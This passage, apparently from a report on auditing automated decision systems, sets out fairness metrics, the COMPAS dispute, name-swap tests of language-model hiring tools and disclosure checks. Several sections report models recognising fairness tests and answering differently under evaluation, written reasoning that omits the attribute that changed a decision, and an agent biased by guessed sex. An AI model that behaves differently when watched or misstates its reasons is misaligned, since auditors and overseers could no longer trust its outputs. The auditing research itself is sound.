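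Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that this test can miss large differences. In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same average but different spreads. Suppose both groups average 50, with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 15 in group B:

| Cut-off score | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
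| 40 | 98% | 75% | 0.76, B lower |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2% | 25% | 0.09, A lower |

The median test gives a perfect result of 1.0, but an employer that interviews only people who score above 60 would reject almost everyone in group A. An earlier draft of the city's rules compared average scores, and that test would also have given 1.0.

Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the London company Holistic AI, also examined real data from a recruitment company. Ten models had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, and the company passed those who scored at least 50. The researchers compared the impact ratios at that cut-off with those at the median, separately for sex and ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four, all concerning ethnicity, one test put a group below 0.8 and the other did not. The median test missed the problem in three of the four:

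| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The first disagreement is trivial, since ratios of 0.800 and 0.786 are nearly the same. The other three are larger, but the researchers did not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

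They proposed two alternatives that use the whole range of scores: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. For the third model, people of two or more ethnicities had an average ratio of 0.83 but reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. Both measures also give equal weight to all cut-offs, including those no employer would use, unless the auditor adjusts the measures.

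The researchers recommend using the actual cut-off if it is known. An auditor of the invented employer's tool would ask for each job's cut-off and test the tool at that cut-off and at any other a recruiter can choose. If recruiters work down a ranked list until they have enough interviews, the auditor can compare the groups' shares among the top 10 or top 50. A result at one cut-off may not hold at a much stricter one. Wilson and colleagues found that one pymetrics model satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but this doesn't show that it would satisfy the rule for an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

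## Comparing errors and scores between groups

Equal selection rates are the wrong goal when the thing a system is trying to detect is more common in one group than in another. A breast cancer test should flag far more women than men, because far more women have the disease. Patients care whether the test misses tumours or raises false alarms more often in one group than in another, and these two errors cause different kinds of harm.

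An auditor can count a tool's mistakes only if someone eventually learns the correct answers. The invented employer learns whether applicants could do the job only if it hires them, so it never learns about suitable applicants whom the tool rejected. To find some of them, it could interview a random sample of rejected applicants along with the recommended ones, without telling the interviewers which were which.

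### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | What an applicant might ask |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects | I can do this job. How likely was the tool to reject me? |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool recommends | I was a weak candidate. Do weak candidates from other groups get more interviews? |
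| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of recommended applicants who are suitable | The tool recommended me. Does a recruiter have as much reason to trust that as for anyone else? |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates are the same in every group | Would an equally suitable person from another group have had a better chance? |
| Calibration | Among applicants with the same score, the same share is suitable in every group | Does my score of 70 mean the same as a man's 70? |

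Some researchers define calibration more strictly, so that 70% of the people who score 70 must be suitable.

### How the base rate ties the measures together

Suppose a group has N applicants and a share p of them, the base rate, is suitable. The tool recommends pN × (1 − FNR) suitable people. For each of them, it also recommends (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unsuitable people, by the definition of precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N unsuitable applicants gives the false positive rate:

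> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates have to differ too. Here precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
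| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 0.20 | 40 of 800 = 0.05 |

A recommendation is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and suitable applicants are equally likely to get an interview. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

The vendor could close that gap by keeping precision at 0.8 and cutting group A's false positive rate to 0.05. The tool could then recommend only 125 people from group A, 25 of them unsuitable, and would reject 400 of the 500 suitable ones. Alternatively, the vendor could keep the false negative rate at 0.2 and raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20. The tool would then recommend 160 suitable and 160 unsuitable people from group B, so precision there would fall to 0.5, and recruiters might learn to distrust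 its recommendations for that group. This second version satisfies equalised odds but fails the four-fifths rule, because it recommends 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64.

### What the impossibility result proves

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in the strict sense, the average score of suitable people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of unsuitable people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it covers a panel of recruiters as well as software. It doesn't establish which condition to give up, and the paper makes no recommendation.

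Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the conflict to selection rates. When base rates differ, an imperfect but useful score cannot satisfy any two of the following: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and the same meaning in both groups. They also show how much inequality a useful yes/no decision requires. Measure its usefulness as the share of suitable people it recommends minus the share of unsuitable people it recommends. Then:

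> usefulness ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

The version of the tool with equalised odds has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the base rates are 0.3 apart. The gap in selection rates must therefore be at least 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which equals the difference between 50% and 32%.

The theorem in the paper's title is the broader result that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the model will fail some further criterion. This is less alarming for an auditor than it sounds, since that criterion might measure a difference that nobody considers unfair. But an auditor can't conclude from a tool passing three tests that it would pass others.

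Approximate equality is still possible. Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B. The tool treats group A as before, and in group B it recommends 320 of 400 suitable applicants and 96 of 600 unsuitable ones. The false negative rates are equal, the false positive rates are 20% and 16%, and precision is 80% and 77%. The ratio of selection rates is 0.83, so the tool also passes the four-fifths rule.

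Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for such cases systematically. They found that if an auditor tolerates gaps of five percentage points, many combinations of error rates and precision remain possible as long as base rates are less than 20 points apart. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three limits. They usually found some, more easily when base rates were close to 50%. For one Ukrainian school exam, with base rates of 4% for female and 11% for male students, no selection worked. The search is optimistic because it used the true outcomes to decide whom to select. A model that has only the information in a CV might not find an acceptable selection even where one exists.

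Other ways around the impossibility theorem change the problem it addresses. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that the theorem restricts a single output. A vendor can publish calibrated scores and, in some cases, use them to make yes/no decisions with equal error rates across groups, although the precision of those decisions will then differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) assumes that people change their behavior in response to the system, so base rates are not fixed. Equal error rates and equal precision can then coexist. But if one group generally finds it harder to comply, the consequences of the decision must differ by group. In criminal sentencing, that could mean longer sentences for one race, which few courts would accept.

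### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in several US states use COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where they informed decisions about release before trial. It matched them with arrest records for the next two years and counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

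| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend but scored higher risk (FPR) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended but scored low risk (FNR) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored higher risk and reoffended (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

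ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that precision was about equal, and other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated by race. Each side was right by its own measure. Chouldechova showed that a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates because the base rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and precision as white defendants would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

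The disagreement is about what a court owes a defendant. Northpointe's side can argue that people with the same risk should get the same label, and that this alone can produce unequal false positive rates. Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 30% chance of reoffending, and the tool correctly labels only those with a 60% chance as high risk. If they make up half of one group and a fifth of another, the false positive rates are 36% and 13%, even though the tool treats people with the same risk the same way. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

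The reply is that a person who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of detention than a similar person of another race. Differences in criminal records also do not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

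The scores were calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had reoffended, so its data included 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. It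 did not persuade Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing in July 2016 (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Choosing between measures

An auditor who can't require a system to meet every measure has to choose which one decides whether it passes. The choice should start with who bears each mistake. In hiring, a false negative harms a suitable applicant, while a false positive mostly means a wasted interview for the employer, so the false negative rate matters more. Where a model selects people for investigation, as Amsterdam's did with welfare applicants, honest people bear the false positives. In pretrial detention, defendants bear the false positives and possible victims bear the false negatives. Estimates that Chouldechova cites put the cost of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm,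 and choosing a number in that range means deciding how to weigh harm to defendants against harm to possible victims.

The same score can also be used for different purposes. US federal probation officers use a risk score partly to decide who gets help, so a high score can benefit a person, and the people harmed are those wrongly given low scores. Calibration also matters when someone, such as a judge, reads the score itself. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score is uncalibrated, its reader has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

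Next, the auditor should ask who recorded the "true" outcome and how. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the data contain arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Suppose that 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and a tool flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both. If the police catch 75% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, the records will show this:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
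|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 29% | 35% |
| Recorded precision | 55% | 36% |

The tool treats the two groups identically, and its actual false positive rate is 20% in both. In the records, the rate looks higher for the group that the police watch less, because people the tool correctly flagged count as false positives if they reoffend without being caught.

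Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that biased arrest data undermine the usual claim that fairness reduces accuracy, since the accuracy lost is partly accuracy at predicting whom the police arrest. Using causal methods, they conclude that the COMPAS data contain racial bias and that common prediction models make it worse. They concede that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, which weakens any confident claim that the true base rates differ or that they are equal.

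Hiring has the same problem if "suitable" means a good rating from a manager who underrates women. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. If the auditor can't trust the outcome and can't get a better one, such as blind assessments of work samples, comparing error rates is no better than comparing selection rates.

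Finally, the law may settle part of the choice of measure. US employment law starts with a comparison of selection rates between groups, so an employer can't use equalised odds instead. Equalising error rates also often takes a different cut-off score for each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

These considerations suggest that the invented employer should set two pass conditions, one on the selection rates for each job and one on the false negative rates among applicants whom blind interviewers judged suitable. The report should also include precision and false positive rates, without setting thresholds for them, so that readers can see what the employer gave up.

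### Injustice that the measures miss

All these measures ignore how applicants came to differ. If group B has fewer suitable applicants because its members went to worse schools, a tool can satisfy equalised odds and still pass that disadvantage on to the next generation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly criticises the usual measures for treating people as isolated data points, although much unfairness comes from how people are connected, compared and ranked. For example, a route planner might predict traffic well for every driver while diverting customers away from one neighbourhood's shops. On this view, passing an audit can make an unjust arrangement look fair.

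But an audit needs someone who can answer for the result. The employer can't repair the schools, but it can stop rejecting suitable people from group B more often than suitable people from other groups. The criticism also doesn't show that measurement is useless. Ferrara's own response is to build more measures, including ones for networks and rankings.

The reply fails if the employer uses the base rates as an excuse. In the first worked example, the employer could defend a selection-rate ratio of 0.4 by pointing out that only 20% of group B was suitable. The auditor should then examine how the employer defined "suitable". If the definition includes a university degree that the job doesn't need, the employer created part of the difference in base rates.

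### Small groups and intersections

Error rates need more data than selection rates, because each uses only part of a group. Suppose 40 suitable Black women applied and the tool rejected 12 of them, a false negative rate of 30%. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate r in a group of n people is:

> r ± 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n]

This gives 30% ± 14 points, or 16% to 44%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small groups, runs from 18% to 45%. If the tool had rejected nobody, the textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, even though 40 people are too few to show that the tool never makes a mistake. If the 40 were all the Black women who applied and only half were suitable, six rejections out of 20 would also be 30%, but the Wilson interval would run from 15% to 52%.

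Suppose the tool rejected 80 of 400 suitable white men, or 20%. The observed gap is 10 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point advantage for Black women to a 25-point disadvantage. With groups of these sizes, the true gap would have to be about 20 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a 10-point gap as reliably, the auditor would need data on about 225 suitable Black women.

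Ferrara calls the range in which the data cannot reveal a disparity a "no-power zone". Audits that compare a single figure with a fixed threshold don't account for this zone, and Ferrara found that they often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a standard significance test for large groups and, for small ones, Bayesian inference, which expresses the uncertainty as a range of plausible gaps.

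Leaving out the small groups does not solve the problem. Bell and colleagues show that base rates differ at least as much between some combinations of race and sex as they do by race or by sex alone. Equal error rates and equal precision are therefore hardest to reconcile in the groups for which the auditor has the least data. An auditor can combine several years of applications if the tool did not change during that time. If the interval is still too wide, the report should state the interval and record the result as inconclusive.

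## Changing one attribute and comparing the answers

Comparisons between groups always involve different people. If a hiring tool recommends fewer women than men, the women who applied may have had less experience, or the tool may have marked them down for being women. A paired test separates these explanations by giving the tool the same application twice with only one attribute changed, such as a woman's name in place of a man's.

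The method comes from field experiments with matched testers and fictitious résumés. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites a 2021 review by Quillian and Midtbøen of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Researchers who test employers usually have to vary the rest of the résumé too, because a recruiter who received the same résumé under two names might get suspicious. Screening software usually scores each application separately, so an auditor can change only the name and repeat the test thousands of times.

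### Running the test

The auditor first chooses an attribute and a signal for it. A first name can signal sex, and a full name can signal race. Each group needs several names, because any single name has associations of its own. The auditor should also check that the signal works. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked the models they were auditing to identify each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

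Next, the auditor makes two versions of each CV. Pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and anything else that reveals the attribute must change together, and the rest must stay the same. Gaebler and colleagues also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.

The auditor then assigns names to CVs at random and submits the versions in random order. A mistake at this step can create a false gap. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The Black names had ended up on weaker applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications. If the tool ranks several applicants at once, the auditor also has to rotate their order. In this study, the models ranked applicants an average of 0.11 places higher when they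 were listed first.

Testers should submit some identical CVs twice to measure how often the tool changes its answer by chance. They should also replace one man's name with another man's to measure how often a change of name alters the answer even when the gender stays the same.

### An example with 500 CVs

Suppose the auditor of the invented employer's tool makes a man's and a woman's version of 500 CVs and gets these answers:

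| | Woman's version recommended | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version recommended | 210 | 40 |
| Man's version rejected | 18 | 232 |

The tool recommends 250 of the men (50%) and 228 of the women (45.6%), a gap of 4.4 percentage points. In 442 pairs, both versions got the same answer. If the name made no difference, the other 58 pairs should split about evenly, but 40 favour the man and 18 the woman. McNemar's test measures how unusual that split is. With b pairs favouring the man and c favouring the woman:

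> χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the result is 21² ÷ 58 = 7.6, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With n pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

> (b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

This gives a range from 1.4 to 7.4 points.

The earlier measures would have missed this gap. The impact ratio is 0.91, well above 0.8. The pooled z-test gives only 1.4 because it treats the two sets of 500 CVs as coming from different people. Pairing is more sensitive because it compares each CV with an altered copy of itself, so differences in experience or education cancel out.

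Some of the 58 changed answers may be due to chance, so they don't mean that the tool would discriminate against 58 people. If the tool also changes its answer on 30 of the 500 CVs when the auditor resubmits them unaltered, chance may explain about half of the 58 changes. But random changes should favour men and women about equally often, so they would not easily explain why 22 more changes favoured men than women.

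Five hundred pairs are too few to rule out small gaps. If 58 answers changed and split evenly between the two directions, the interval would still extend 3 points on either side of zero. Narrowing that to 2 points on either side would take about 1,100 CVs. The calculation also requires the pairs to be independent. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested four pairs for each job advertisement, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole advertisements.

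Comparing more than two groups can make chance look like bias. An auditor might compare the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) proved in *AgentFairBench* that, if scores are normally distributed, the gap will average about 2.25 times the difference even when the tool treats all six groups alike. In an earlier draft, they had interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

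### What a paired test misses

Gaebler and colleagues show why an auditor might want both impact ratios and paired tests. They first had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs and calculated ordinary impact ratios. At the strictest cut-off, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, but at the next cut-off it selected white applicants more often. The estimates were imprecise, and differences in qualifications could have produced either pattern. Only the paired test could show whether the model responded to race itself, as signalled by names and other details.

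A tool can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. If the vendor deletes names before scoring, changing them has no effect, but other parts of the CV may still be proxies for race or sex. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

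The test also does not account for differences between the people who apply. A tool that penalises career breaks will mark down both versions of a CV with a break. If more women than men have breaks, the tool will reject more women, but only a comparison of selection rates will show this disparity.

Names can signal social class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues checked how models interpreted the names in their study, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred also varied with race. A gap between Black and white names could therefore partly reflect class. The applicant loses the interview whether the cause is race or class, but an auditor should report the result as a response to the names rather than to race alone.

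### Results for language models

For their paired test, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated each version from 1 to 5. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The researchers then varied the test on one model, GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white school district.

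Later studies of newer models have produced conflicting results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added real companies' descriptions of their culture to the prompt, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used CVs in a Japanese format. The table compares these two with the other recent studies:

| Study | Models | Size | Result |
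|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | 111 real IT CVs, many prompts | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released 2023–2026 | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for sex | The 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9; later ones showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants (by up to 3.0) and women (by up to 5.8) |
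| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | 5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 CVs, 43,200 requests | All five favoured women |
| Morla and colleagues | 4 | 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage | Small differences in some hiring tests, with white men's names scoring lowest |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 40,726 requests in the same three fields | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
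| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older | 2,484 CVs in 12 versions | Men's versions got salary estimates 1–3% higher |

One reason for the conflict is that models have changed, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on every model, and only the 2023 model, GPT-3.5, significantly favoured white or male names. They suspect that developers' later training pushed models in the other direction, but they did not test this. Within OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white applicants to 0.6 points in favour of Black applicants, and then was no longer significant.

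Studies also differ in how they signal the attribute. Keita and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns, and also gave men's CVs words such as "decisive" and women's CVs words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Masculine wording raised the salary estimate for all four models in both of the recruiter roles they were told to play. With the wording fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three models in one role and only one model in the other. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a larger study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals for the same group could reverse the direction of the measured bias.

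Karvonen and Marks found that bias could depend on the context given in the prompt. The models showed almost no bias when given a short, generic prompt that warned against it. When the researchers added information about Meta, three leading commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points despite the same warning. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

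Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated an average callback gap of 0.2 points against Black applicants across their five models, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 in their favour. That interval excludes an average gap as large as those Gao and colleagues found in several models. However, an average can hide a gap in one model, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

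Most of these results contradict the common expectation that current models reject applicants for having Black or female names. They don't show that the invented employer's tool is free of such bias, because the tool has its own prompt, job descriptions and cut-off score. A vendor's assurance that it had told the model to ignore sex wouldn't show this either. In the Japanese study, such an instruction made no meaningful difference, although removing the name eliminated nearly all of the measured effect.

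### Wording and models that recognise a test

Small changes in a prompt can affect a language model's answers, so an auditor should repeat the test with several wordings. In hiring tests, however, Gaebler and colleagues found only modest variation from rewording alone, and Vohra and Ravikiran detected none with two paraphrases.

Short-answer bias benchmarks appear to be less stable. These ask a model to complete a sentence or choose between options, for example whether a person with a moustache is "he", "she" or "they". Gao and Kreiss (*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, 2025) tested six open models and found that making a prompt look more like a gender test changed the preferred pronoun in roughly half of cases. The models chose "they" more often and "he" less. Small changes to the prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias. Tang and colleagues (*In-Situ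 Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, 2026) found that prompt details unrelated to fairness accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores and changed the models' rankings.

Tang and colleagues instead varied identities in 8 million conversations between models and measured how firmly the models held their positions and how readily they accepted others' views. The patterns were more stable, but these conversations are also unlike CV screening, so an auditor still has to test the hiring tool itself.

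Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a fairness or bias test. They also ranked all four equally when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have given equal ranks because the applications were equally strong, not to hide a preference.

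To disguise the test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many requests, so that no single request contained an obvious comparison. Only 2% of the models' unprompted descriptions then called it a fairness test. Disguise matters because recognizing a test can change a model's answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were under evaluation greatly reduced a different bias, in which their own values influenced their answers. An auditor of a hiring tool can disguise a test by submitting the two versions of a CV separately, through the normal application form and among ordinary applications.

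Changing one attribute and comparing the answers can reveal an influence on a model's decision that its stated reasons omit. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Auditing each decision

A paired test produces an average, which doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the tool would have recommended them as a member of another group. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes repeating the comparison for every real decision. The auditor resets the applicant's protected attributes and their known proxies to those of the favoured group, then scores the application again:

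> shift = original score − score after the reset

A negative shift means the attributes lowered the score. If the reset changes the decision, the auditor flags it for a person to review.

Barach tested this on a model that predicts high incomes from US census data, treating each prediction as a hiring decision. Resetting sex, race and age changed 8% of 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9%, about 130 people, went from rejected to recommended. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would have found 55% of these people, compared with 6% if reviewers had chosen cases by group. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the score after the reset also determines who counts as harmed, so an auditor who has calculated it can already list everyone affected.

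The remaining changes, about 7% of decisions, went from recommended to rejected. Barach used logistic regression, in which resetting every attribute to its most favourable value could not lower anyone's score. The reset must therefore have used an unfavourable value for at least one attribute, perhaps age. Auditors using this method should check the baseline before trusting the flags.

Even changing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women only from 0.08 to 0.45. Barach had treated education and working hours as legitimate qualifications and left them unchanged, but both were correlated with the protected attributes. The reset would be even harder for the employer's screening tool, because proxies can appear anywhere in the text of a CV.

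### Auditing an agent's log

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, may act on an attribute that nobody gave them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that manages loans. The lender does not record customers' sex, but the agent guesses it from their names and records the guess in its log. To find out whether the guess affects the agent's actions, the auditor divides the accounts into ten bands by the risk score the agent received and, within each band, compares customers the agent guessed were women with those it guessed were men.

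In an artificial log of 6,000 accounts, the agent proposed an adverse action, such as freezing an account, 6 percentage points more often for customers it presumed to be women than for presumed men at equal risk. The log contained this bias by design, so the result shows that the test can detect a known bias, but not how common such bias is. The agent guessed the wrong sex for 902 customers and proposed adverse action against 314 of them (35%). This is close to the overall rate, so most of the 314 would probably have faced adverse action anyway. Still, an audit that used only customers' true sex would not reveal that the agent had frozen a man's account because it took him for a woman.

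The test works only if the agent records its guess. Claude's reasoning did not mention a guess in the 63 changed decisions, which suggests that the agent may not record it. The test also compares different customers, who may differ in ways that the risk score doesn't capture. An auditor who can rerun the agent could avoid both problems by changing only the name on each account. Morla and colleagues did something similar with prompts that let a model ask for more information before deciding, but the models never received any or used a tool. Their results may not hold for agents that search databases, send emails or freeze accounts.

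## Testing disclosure

A hiring tool can pass every discrimination test while the people it rejects have no idea that software read their CVs. A disclosure test looks for this kind of failure by asking five questions about a piece of information, listed here from the easiest to the hardest to answer:

| Question | Test | How the invented employer might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the information exist? | Document check: list every required item and look for each | It has no notice for people who apply by email |
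| Can the intended reader find it? | Timed search by people who have never seen the website | The notice is on page 9 of the privacy policy |
| Is it complete? | List of indicators, each scored yes or no | The notice omits how to request a review |
| Is it true? | Comparison with logs or an independent measurement | The notice promises a human check that the logs don't show |
| Can the reader act on it? | Comprehension test with real users | Readers understand the notice but send their requests to the wrong address |

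The second and fifth questions depend on who the reader is. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should consider who a disclosure is for and what decision it might inform. Their example is Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which the company publishes to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. Those readers need technical detail that would be useless to a job applicant.

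### Five tests of one notice

The employer passes the transparency criterion in the earlier table if it meets two conditions. First, all 50 sampled rejection notices are on time and state both that the tool played a part and how to get a human review. Second, at least 18 of 20 test readers can repeat both facts.

Suppose the employer meets all these conditions. The auditor then makes three further checks:

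- Twenty other people get five minutes on the employer's website to find out how to request a review, as an applicant who had deleted the email would have to. Only 12 manage it.
- The notice also contains the sentence "A recruiter considers every application." According to the computer records, recruiters opened 31 of the 400 files that the tool rejected in that period.
- The auditor asks the original 20 readers to request a review. Nine reach the right form. The other 11 reply to the email, which came from an address that nobody reads.

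The employer passed with a notice that is partly false and that half the readers could not use. The criterion is flawed because it tests whether readers remember the notice but not whether the notice matches the logs. A better criterion would require every factual statement in the notice to match the logs and count the readers who succeed in requesting a review.

Twenty readers is also a small sample. If 18 of them understand the notice, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, so as many as 30% of applicants might not understand it. The readers should resemble the applicants, because an experienced recruiter already knows what a "human review" is.

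### Chatbots, documents and registers

A tester can check whether a company tells people they are talking to a chatbot by acting as a customer. The tester opens a conversation on every website and app where the company offers the bot, in each language, and records whether a notice appears before the first answer. A notice on the company's own site might disappear when the company connects the same bot to a messaging service. A missing notice is harder to interpret when the tester doesn't know whether the organisation uses AI, a problem that also affects checks of hiring notices under Local Law 144.

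Model and system documentation is mainly for buyers, engineers and auditors. In *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) drew up 56 criteria for auditing decision systems, covering the data, the model, the code and the whole system. They point out that openness about how developers built a system does not necessarily make its decisions explainable. A vendor could describe its training data thoroughly and still be unable to tell an applicant why the tool rejected her.

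An auditor can test whether such documentation is usable by giving it to an engineer who has never worked with the vendor and asking them a question the employer might have, such as which cut-off scores the vendor tested for bias. If the engineer has to call the vendor to answer it, the documentation has failed on that question.

Public registers list the algorithms that government bodies use. Their main weakness is that they leave systems out, so an auditor has to compare them with contracts and budgets, as the journalists did with New York State's AI inventory. If contract records show 40 systems and the register contains 26 of them, it is about 65% complete for systems bought under contract. Tools that agencies built themselves leave no contracts to check, so if agencies are less likely to register those, the figure could be too high for the government as a whole.

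### Whether the stated reason is the real one

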